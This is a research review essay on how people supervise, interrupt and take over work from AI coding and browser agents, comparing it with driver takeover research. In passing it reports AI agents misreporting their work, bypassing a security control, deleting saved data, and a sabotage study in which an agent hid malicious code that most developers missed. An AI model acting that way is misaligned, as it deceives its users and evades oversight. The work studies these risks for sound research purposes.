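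In the same data, people were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

### What people do while the agent works

Logs of prompts and actions do not show where the user is looking. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) instead watched 19 Microsoft developers as they used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to work on 33 open issues in projects the developers already knew.

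The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their 269 prompts. They stopped it early for only 11%, and usually preferred to let it finish and then ask for changes. After 23% of prompts, they relied on what they had seen during the run and did not check the result further.

One developer guessed from a test's running time that it would fail. The developer worked on the problem by hand until the agent discovered the failure, rather than stopping the agent to explain. In a log, it would look as if the developer hadn't noticed the problem.

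The 84% probably overstates how much people watch in ordinary work. The developers knew researchers were observing them, had to think aloud, and were mostly new to this kind of agent. Sessions were scheduled for only an hour, and few people would watch a screen that closely all day.

People who use agents every day describe a less steady pattern. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers, for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Their agents typically ran for 15 seconds to several minutes, but the users could not tell in advance how long a run would take. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

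Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record of its steps hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they meant to. One participant regularly failed to notice that a run had finished, even when waiting for it.

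These users move between watching the agent, like a Level 2 driver, and leaving it to work, like a Level 3 driver, often within the same task. While they watch, they may understand too little to know when to step in. They also lose track of the task while they are away and may have to reconstruct it when they return.

Pu and colleagues tried to keep people from switching away by adding a side chat that lists the decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests ideas to explore. In a test with 16 people, participants switched away less and noticed details they had forgotten to specify. They also reported more mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

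### Mistakes that nobody stops

The biggest gap in the logs is that they don't show when a user should have stepped in but didn't. Suppose two users each interrupt 5% of turns. The first user's agent goes wrong in 5% of turns, and the user catches every mistake. The second user's agent goes wrong in 20% of turns, and the user catches only a quarter of the mistakes. We could tell these users apart only with an independent record of the agents' mistakes.

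It is difficult to ask users about mistakes they never noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found 4,367 posts, among 163,487 from Reddit, that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories. The most common was an agent that kept running without making progress, at 15% of reported instances. In another 10%, the agent misreported what it had done, for example by saying it had updated a file when it had not.

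They then surveyed 73 experienced users, and only about half could describe a specific failure from memory. When participants read concrete scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. The number of participants who had experienced a category was unrelated to how often they mentioned it unprompted or how often it appeared on Reddit. Complaints are therefore useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

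Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated an agent bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, and only 5 of the 17 people asked about it said they had experienced it. It may be rare, or people may usually miss it. These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, from 14 to 17 people per category, so they suggest which kinds of failure people might miss but not how many they miss.

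Finished code provides more direct evidence. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each change. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 where the user and the agent had both written some and 0.12 where the user had written everything. If the scanner was right, nobody caught these weaknesses before the code was committed. But agents may have worked on riskier kinds of code, so the whole difference can't be attributed to poor supervision.

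Both kinds of log also contain little information about users who give up. Baumann's data omit sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. Anthropic estimates that novices ended 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble with a failed task and no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Some of these users may have done the work themselves afterwards, but the session logs would not show it.

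Other mistakes are found only after the work seems finished. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that coding agents had submitted and projects had accepted between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those they could track for 30 days, 4.5% later needed a fix to the change itself. In the same projects over the same period, agents' changes were about 1.6 times as likely as people's to need one.

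The same agent submitted 69.6% of these fixes, a person submitted 27.4%, and a different agent submitted the rest. Excluding OpenAI's Codex, which does not mark its commits (saved sets of changes), 54.1% of the agents' pull requests contained only agent-marked commits before acceptance. Many of the others probably include some work by a person, although these agents sometimes leave their own commits unmarked.

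People may have stepped in on more than 27.4% of the faulty changes. A developer who finds a bug can tell the agent to repair it, and the fix then appears under the agent's name. The project's history records who submitted the repair, but it may not show who noticed the problem.

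## How well people carry on an AI agent's work

A user who clicks "Take over task" inherits work that an agent began. They may then do it badly because they lack one of three things:

- Knowledge of this task. The user doesn't know what the agent has done, why it did it, or how it has left the files or the booking. A driver who looks up from a film has the same problem, and so can an expert.
- General skill. The user can't do this kind of work well, because they are out of practice or never learned it. Bainbridge feared this for plant operators.
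- Willingness to persist. The user could do the work but gives up when it gets hard.

These losses need different remedies. A good summary of the agent's work could restore a user's knowledge of the task, but it would not teach them to program. The experiments that most resemble a takeover often do not separate the three losses. In most of them, people take over finished work or start a new problem instead of stepping in partway through.

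### Extending code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a five-by-five variant of tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

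After at most 50 minutes, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this, so the agent group no longer had the agent. Only 16% of the students said they had expected to extend their code.

The agent group built the first website faster and more accurately, but understood it less well. The table shows the share of correct answers. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

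| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03, not significant |

If the four kinds of question count equally, the agent group scored 67% and the chatbot group 84%.

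The largest gap is probably the least worrying, because people recognise wording they typed themselves and the agent group had typed little. That group did only slightly better than a coin toss. The questions about purpose matter more, because someone who doesn't know what a function is for will struggle to decide where to connect a reset button. The groups did equally well on the last kind of question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. If the second explanation is right, they know what the agent has produced but not how it works.

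In both groups, students who did better on a web programming quiz beforehand understood their code better. In the agent group, however, quiz scores did not predict how good the first website was. A teacher or employer could not have told from the finished websites which students understood their code.

Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file showed better understanding, averaging 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sent the next prompt without reviewing the last edit. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on the quiz. Its average on the questions was still below the chatbot group's.

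### Why better code did not lead to better extensions

The agent group scored slightly higher than the chatbot group on the extension task, but the difference was not significant. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first website, the agent group did worse.

This is because the agent had given its users a head start. A student whose game already detects a win only has to add one more rule, while other students must build the detection first. The scoring increases this head start, because six of the 12 criteria for the extension fail automatically if the game has no working turns or no way to detect a win.

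A path analysis separates the head start from the effect of weaker understanding. Compared with using the chatbot, using the agent changed the extension score by these amounts:

- +17.7 percentage points through the better starting code
- −20.4 points through weaker comprehension
- +6.5 points through everything else, which is not significant

The sum is +3.8 points (95% confidence interval about −16 to +24). Comparing students who started from equally good code removes the first item and leaves about −14 points.

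That −14 isn't a reliable estimate of the harm done by the agent. Almost everyone in the agent group had a good website after the first task, but the chatbot users who had one were probably among the strongest in their own group. Controlling for initial accuracy therefore compares ordinary agent users with unusually able chatbot users. The analysis also adjusts for quiz score, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture all of the difference in ability. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without these adjustments avoids the problem, and shows no clear advantage for either group.

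The agent left its users with better work but less understanding of it, and in this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out. They might not for someone who steps in halfway. These students took over a website that mostly worked, whereas a user who stops an agent because it has gone wrong takes over faulty work that they also understand poorly.

### Complete work that its owner can't explain

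Professionals have the same problem on a harder task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists 30 minutes with a coding agent to prototype a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information.

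Left to itself, the agent built the stand-in from the same columns it then used to make predictions. The model looked about 90% accurate because it was recovering a pattern the agent had put there. This flaw appeared in 11 of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model. Two experts recognised it in their own model, but no novices did.

Participants who understood their work better had generally finished less of it. The seven with high understanding had completed an average of 30% of what the task required, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding. Part of this trade-off comes from the time limit, because someone who spent half an hour exploring the data had that much less time to finish the notebook. The scoring also left out questions about parts a participant had not built, which may have made a high score easier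 for people who had built little.

Experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had divided the work among three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Evidently, even skilled people don't understand a particular task if they never look at the work. One data scientist kept control and understood everything but finished little. The same person said that after AI has built the whole process, "it's difficult for me to go back".

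### When the help disappears

The students who extended their websites had to work with unfamiliar code and had also just lost their agent's help. Losing help may change how people work even when they aren't taking over anyone's work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

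The AI in these experiments was a chat assistant running GPT-5, not an agent. It already had each problem and its solution, and would give the answer on request. Participants solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading problems, with its help. They then lost the assistant without warning and were given three more problems to do alone, though they knew that some problems would come without help. A control group worked alone throughout. Nobody had to carry on half-finished work, so the experiments can detect a loss of skill or persistence, but not a loss of knowledge about a particular task.

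The table shows the results on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2: fractions | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7%, not significant |
| 3: reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to ensure that the remaining participants could handle basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. The AI group therefore kept many weak participants of the kind excluded from the control group.

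The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had help. The exclusions then removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still significant, but the gap in skipped problems was not (p = 0.24). Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect varied between users. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. However, people chose how to use the assistant, and their choice probably partly reflected ability or motivation, because those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group.

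Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the solve rate mixes giving up with getting the answer wrong. Counting only attempted problems roughly separates the two. In the second experiment, the AI group attempted 90% of the problems and solved 71%, or 79% of its attempts. The control group solved 83% of its attempts, so some of the 6-point gap remains on attempted problems.

The control group probably did better because they had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to erase anyone's knowledge of fractions. Missing practice is a milder problem than losing a skill, although it could add up over years.

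The effect on persistence was clear in the reading experiment but uncertain in the better fractions experiment. The results are also hard to apply to agents. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping questions, whereas someone with a half-booked flight has a reason to carry on. But that person can usually give the task back to the agent, which the participants could not do. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the help ended, so it is not known whether the effect lasts even an hour.

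### Skills that people never acquire

Beginners who work with AI may not learn what they would need to take over from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who were learning Trio, a Python library. Some worked with AI assistance and the others wrote the code by hand.

On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, an effect size of 0.74, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. People who step in on an agent's work need this skill, since they often do so because something has failed.

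Developers who delegated the coding completely saved some time but learned less, according to the abstract of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. As in the fractions experiment, they chose how to work, so the comparison doesn't show that delegation caused the whole difference.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when later tested without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

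These experiments found different average effects, but in all of them people who use AI to understand the material tend to learn, while people who have it produce the result tend not to. An agent is built to produce the result, so its users are probably closer to the second group. None of these experiments shows that an experienced person loses a skill after months of delegating.

### Whether users notice what they have missed

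Lost knowledge of a task should be the easiest of the three losses to repair, because the agent's record contains much of what the user lacks. But the user has to realise that something is missing. Balepur's students could partly judge how much they understood, as those who rated their own understanding higher also tended to score higher on the questions.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) had 37 people supervise an agent that appeared to be working but was replayed from recordings. The agent handled tasks across several applications, such as moving an event without changing other records. Each person used both a chat window beside the agent's screen and TaskVM, a prototype that lists what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show.

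At some points, participants rated their confidence and then answered three questions about what the agent had changed, which goals now applied and what limits it had to respect. With the chat window, their average confidence was 70.8%, but they got all three right 45.0% of the time (9 of 20). With TaskVM, their average confidence was 70.4%, and they got all three right 57.1% of the time (12 of 21). Yang and colleagues describe these gaps as overconfidence. They don't claim to have shown that TaskVM reduces it, because only eight people answered questions with both interfaces.

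Participants gave one confidence rating for three questions, so whether they were overconfident depends on what they meant by 70%. If they expected to get about 70% of the individual questions right, they were well calibrated with the chat window, where 73% of answers were correct, and underconfident with TaskVM, where 85% were. The results are stronger evidence that people missed things about the state of the task than that they were unaware of missing them.

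Yang and colleagues also scored people's interventions with TaskVM and with a chat window. With each interface, 18 of the 35 scored interventions had produced the right result by the end of the trial. Participants nonetheless felt more in control with TaskVM, rating it 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.6 for the chat window. They typically took 85 seconds to intervene with TaskVM and 66 with the chat window, a difference that could be due to chance.

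No participant succeeded with both interfaces, and all but one succeeded with exactly one. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, we would expect about nine of the 37 participants to have succeeded with both. Something else in the schedule, perhaps which task came with which interface, probably decided many of the outcomes, so the figure of about one in two is a weak estimate of how often people step in successfully.

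### Finding the decisions worth checking

A user who returns to a long task has no time to check every step, so it would help to know which of the agent's decisions need attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could identify these decisions and point to the evidence.

One of their tests uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. Given the plain record up to the objection, eight AI models acting as monitors cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. The average for three of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest third.

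Sun and colleagues organised the record by grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed it and linking every item to its source. This helped all eight models find relevant evidence more often, in 37% to 61% of the sessions.

The researchers also imitated silent failures by altering programs so that they still passed all their existing tests but no longer did what their documentation described. Even with the organised evidence, the best model scored only 0.61 out of 1 for locating the altered code.

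These tests had no human overseers. A user has the advantage over a monitor of knowing what they wanted, so they might recognise an unwelcome decision at once. But they read far more slowly than a monitor and may not open the record at all. The results are evidence that long records are hard to search, which is a problem for anyone who has to use one to catch up.

### How much a summary saves

The most detailed measurements of catching up come from AI agents that take over from each other. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at up to three points in each of 75 tasks: after its first change to the code, its first test result, and its first attempt to fix a failed test. A second agent then continued from the same files, with either no other information, the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed headings such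 as what had changed and what remained uncertain.

"Handoff debt" is the extra effort the second agent spends rediscovering what the first already knew. The table shows the median number of steps the second agent needed, with the share of tasks solved in brackets. A step is an action by the agent or a result it gets back.

| Agent taking over | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
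|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

A summary cut the number of steps by 30% to 46%. It had less effect on how many tasks were solved, and the increase was significant only for Devstral. The overall shares of solved tasks also overstate how well the agents continued unfinished work, because at 61 of the 181 interruptions the code already passed the official tests and the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 interruptions where the work was simply unfinished, agents completed 14% to 24% of the tasks with only the files and 24% to 28% with the best form of handoff.

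Rediscovering what the first agent knew took the most steps after a failed test. Taking over at that point with only the files, Qwen needed 122 steps and Devstral 191. The files contain the latest attempt, but not which test failed or what the first agent was trying to fix. A user who steps in because an agent is stuck takes over at the same kind of point.

A handoff's content matters as well as its length. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six AI models either the most recent part of an agent's record or structured notes of the same length. The notes helped all six find the relevant code and helped five of them continue the work. In some of the study's tasks, the first agent had already changed the address on an order, and the second had to recognise this and avoid repeating the change. Similarly, a person who takes over a booking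 needs to know which payments have already been made.

This is only indirect evidence about people, because saving an AI agent steps is not the same as saving a person time, and an AI model can take in a long log at once. The full log in KC and Budathoki's experiment added about 80,000 characters to the typical starting prompt. At six characters per word and 240 words per minute, a person would need almost an hour to read it. The summary added about 2,600 characters, which would take less than two minutes to read. The full log saved the AI agents the most steps, but the summary would probably be more useful to people. A summary may also save people less than it saves an agent that starts with only the original request and the files, because people set the goal themselves and may have watched some of the work.

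People may also be too quick to believe what they read. KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat the notes as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on them, but still found cases where the notes left out something crucial or the second agent trusted them too much. If an agent wrongly believes it has updated a file, it will probably write in its summary that the file is up to date, and a user who catches up only from that summary will believe the same thing.

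## Where the comparison with driving holds and where it fails

A car and a browser agent have little in common as machines, so the case for applying driving research to agents has to rest on the people who use them. It goes like this:

1. People can attend to only a few things at once, forget what they don't use and lose skills they don't practise.
2. When a machine does a job for them, they have less need to attend, remember or practise.
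3. An AI agent does a job for its user.
4. A user who steps in will therefore know less and perform worse than someone who had been doing the work all along, just as a driver does.

The second step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how the machine divides the work with its user. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people who kept some of the decisions lost less awareness than people who made none. An agent that leaves its user real decisions may therefore cause a smaller loss than a Level 3 car. The argument also predicts only the direction of the effect, so we can't use it to estimate whether a user will need two seconds, seven seconds or twenty minutes to take back control.

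*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar argument from aviation and calls one part of it "the takeover challenge". Its example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet even though he had been in the cockpit throughout.

### The claim that oversight wears people out

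Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the fullest version of this case for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on research about automation in general, and little of it is about driving. They argue that someone has to oversee the agent while it works, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do wrong and checking the finished output misses some errors. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done.

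The user then has to follow plans, reasoning and tool calls that appear faster than anyone can read them, and judge each request for approval as an expert would. People in this position take shortcuts by assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" because relying on shortcuts gives people less practice at the judgement they need.

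Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that takeover experiments do not cover. Suppose a tired user approves an action because the explanation sounds good. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and its users check even less. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

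Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user evaluates results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a running plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The difference from search engines is real, but the evidence that people get worse over time is weak. It includes users' own reports and an EEG study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity while a machine does part of the work does not show that anyone has lost an ability. The experiments on students and new programmers did not follow anyone through months of delegating, so the lasting decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe is still a prediction.

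The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they say that explanations can be wrong and that even a correct one is of little use to someone too tired to read it. No interface can fix a job that consists of approving requests all day. Driving research gives some support to this caution, since displays of the car's planned path raised drivers' trust in a car that kept failing.

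The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated AI that well aligned, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Better alignment should reduce silent failures, but some users discover what they want only by watching the agent choose, and they would still have to step in.

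The best evidence for the attention part of the argument is a sabotage experiment cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Even when a monitor had warned them, 56% accepted malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code. On Volvo's test track, 28% of the drivers who had to act hit an object in plain view. The two percentages are not comparable, because the coding agent hid the problem, but in both cases people trusted a system they were supposed to be checking.

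### A paused agent can usually wait

A car keeps moving however long its driver needs to think, but an agent that has paused for approval usually waits. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes stepping in on continuous real-time control from stepping in on a decision about a single case. A driver who sees small children walking towards a self-parking car has to stop it at once, but a plant operator who is automatically warned that a pump needs replacing can ignore the warning for a while and see whether the pump keeps working.

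Most of what browser and coding agents do is closer to the pump than to the parking car. Takeover times of two or three seconds therefore don't predict how long a user will take, and a seven-second budget is irrelevant. Eriksson's drivers are a better guide, because they had no deadline and differed widely in how soon they responded.

Being able to pause also changes how a user should respond to a suspected silent failure. A driver who brakes hard for no reason may cause a collision, so it is understandable to hesitate and see whether the car will handle the situation. A user can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, and a needless stop often wastes only a minute. But the ability to pause helps only if the user suspects that something is wrong.

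Users who step in on an agent are sometimes under time pressure too, often without knowing it. The agent may stop halfway through a change and leave files that no longer work together. While it waits, a login may expire, a colleague may edit the same document, or an airline may release a held seat. And an agent that has not noticed its own mistake doesn't pause at all.

### What happened earlier

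Drivers who take over need to know the positions and speeds of the other cars. They can see most of this through the windows, and they don't need to know which vehicles they passed ten minutes ago. That is why the people who watched Lu's traffic clips needed only seconds to reconstruct most of a scene.

An agent's user has to find out what has already happened. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, give the example of a person whose worksheet generator loses line breaks both on screen and in its PDFs. The person hands the problem to an agent, goes to a meeting and returns an hour later to a message that the work is finished. The preview looks right, but the agent has not fixed the PDFs. To notice this, the user has to remember the original request and compare it with what the agent changed.

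Hapuarachchi and Edwards separate three things an interface might do for the user: keep the agent running, help the user find the work again, and help them recover its context. They argue that existing tools do the first well and the third badly. Their software gives each project a virtual room with desks, on the theory that returning to a familiar place will remind users what they meant to do there. They have not yet tested this on anyone else. One of their screenshots shows a desk labelled "working" after the agent had reported that it was done, so users still need to look at the work rather than rely on the status label.

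People can need minutes to catch up even when they return to their own work. Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. Among sessions that included editing, the first edit came within a minute in only 10% and after more than half an hour in about 30%. In the data that included detailed navigation records, programmers started editing without first visiting other parts of the code in 7.5% of sessions.

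These delays are longer than the time needed just to return to the task, because they include debugging and reading that the programmers might have had to do anyway. They also come from substantial programming work, and a user who only has to confirm a delivery address will need far less time. But they suggest that for complex tasks, agent users will need minutes to catch up, while drivers need seconds.

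### Predictions from interrupted tasks

Research on interruptions leads to competing predictions. It models the person as someone returning to a task they had put aside, which describes an agent's user at least as well as comparing them to a driver does.

Its main theory comes from Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*. A goal here is an intention, such as "check whether the fare includes a bag". Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active one guides what the person does next. Altmann and Trafton calculate activation as:

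activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. If they don't think of it again, activation falls by about 0.35 each time T doubles. A goal therefore loses as much activation between 10 and 20 seconds as between 10 and 20 minutes, so most of the forgetting happens early.

Newer goals soon become more active than the old one, and the person then needs a cue to recall the old one. The cue works only if the person noticed it while thinking of the goal, before turning away, so the last few seconds before an interruption matter. Someone whose phone is ringing can look at the line they were about to change, and seeing that line afterwards will remind them of the change.

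Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested how delays affect resumption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder and were repeatedly switched to tracking a moving target with the mouse. In the second of three experiments, the breaks lasted from 3 to 58 seconds. The time to the next click after a break closely followed this curve:

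resumption time in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of break in seconds)

The curve gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second break and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the increase came in the first 15 to 25 seconds. Errors in choosing the next step rose from 2% to 10%.

If the curve held for an hour, far beyond the range tested, it would predict a resumption time of only 2.6 seconds. Parnin and Rugaber's programmers usually took minutes, probably because they had to understand a program again, while the students only had to remember which button came next. The theory explains how users remember what they wanted, which is only part of catching up.

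For that part, it makes predictions that driving research does not. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had a chance to prepare before the break, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed by the time they returned. An agent changes the cues as it works, so a user who leaves a page of search results may return to a payment form. It should help to show the user something they saw before leaving, such as the original request and the agreed plan, with the agent's changes marked.

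Research on interruptions is also relevant to when an agent should ask for help, because an alert interrupts whatever else the user is doing. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 16 people corrected documents, summarised videos and searched the web. A news story sometimes filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it. Annoyance was 56% higher when the story appeared at a bad moment, such as in the middle of a correction, than at a good one, such as just after a correction. People also rated the well-timed interruptions as 43% more respectful of their work.

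The timing of alerts did not significantly change how long people spent on their tasks or how quickly they returned to them, though the software recorded times only to the nearest second. A well-timed alert may be more welcome without helping the user work faster. Better timing could still matter if annoyed users start to ignore alerts. An agent with no deadline can hold an alert until the user finishes a paragraph, which a car that has just detected a blocked lane can't do for its driver.

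Research on driving takeovers overlaps with research on interruptions. *Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as an interruption with ten stages, ending when the driver resumes the suspended activity. But neither field quite matches the situation of someone using an agent. In the usual interruption experiment, the suspended task stays where the person left it. An agent, as Pu and colleagues point out, may finish, get stuck or need input at any moment, so a user who turns to other work has two things to keep track of.

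The user also has no memory of steps that only the agent performed. A good cue can remind them that they wanted a cheap flight to Lisbon, but someone has to tell them about a cancellation they never saw.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose an experiment that would test both parts. Participants would return to projects after a short break and again the next day, to find that an agent had asked a question, fixed only part of a problem or changed something unexpected. To succeed, they would have to state the original goal, explain what had changed and give an appropriate next instruction. This test would measure takeover quality for agents better than the time to the first click does.

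### Records that users can reread

A driver who was watching a film can't replay the last ten minutes of traffic and wouldn't have time to. An agent's user often has both a record of what the agent did and the time to read it. In principle, this should make being out of the loop much less harmful than it is in a car.

Few people will spend almost an hour reading a full log like those in KC and Budathoki's handoff experiment. *Souffleur* (2026) describes the same problem for people returning to a voice conversation: a full transcript helps only someone who reads all of it, and the last few sentences contain too little information. *Calm Agent* (2026) argues that designers should expect users to check on an hours-long task for only a few seconds at a time.

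The length of an absence can matter very little if there is a usable record of the work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes scholarly work in which a person and an AI system resumed a conversation after about fifty days without special effort to reconstruct it. After another long gap, the AI system could not establish the context until the person supplied project documents. This is a description of particular work, not an experiment, but it suggests asking both how long the user was away and how much of the project's state survived.

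An agent's log also leaves out much of what was in the user's mind. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to return to interrupted work. A note such as "must arrive before noon because of the meeting" records a reason the user may never have given the agent. The most useful briefing would therefore combine the user's goal with the agent's changes. It should also link to the evidence, because the agent's account may be wrong.

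### Users who could never do the task

Takeover experiments recruit people who can drive, though some may be out of practice. An agent's user may have delegated a task because they never knew how to do it. For example, a teacher who can't program might have an agent write software. The teacher couldn't take over the programming, no matter what the agent told them about its work.

Stepping in then means stopping the agent, giving it new instructions or finding someone with the right skills. An agent follows new instructions less reliably than a car responds to its steering wheel. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested how web agents built on six AI models responded when users added to, revised or withdrew part of a request during a task. The updates generally improved the results, but even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the new request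 with changes they had already made.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice for operators, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee agents. Practice can preserve or build a skill, but a teacher who needs a worksheet by tomorrow will not learn to program first. That teacher needs evidence they can judge for themselves, such as the preview and the exported PDF side by side. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest assigning oversight to people with the relevant expertise, which is practical in a company but not for someone working alone.

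### One user and several agents

Takeover experiments pair one driver with one car, but a user can run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, 8 of whom most often ran three sessions at a time. Research on drones and robots is a closer comparison here. Researchers estimate "fan-out", the largest number of drones one person can control, from how long a drone can work on its own and how long each interaction takes (*FleetScape*, 2026).

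Time spent catching up on an agent's work can reduce the number of agents one person can handle. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its user's attention. Each cycle takes 12 minutes, so one person could serve four agents if no two needed help at the same time. If the user needs another 2 minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, the cycle grows to 14 minutes, 5 of which need the user's attention. The user can then keep up with only two agents, because 14 ÷ 5 is 2.8.

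Long and colleagues tested software meant to reduce this burden. It helped users plan the work, kept a log of each session and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers completed tickets (small coding tasks) at a 63% higher rate with it and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result suggests that it is easier to build software that shows users which agent needs help than software that helps them decide what to tell it.

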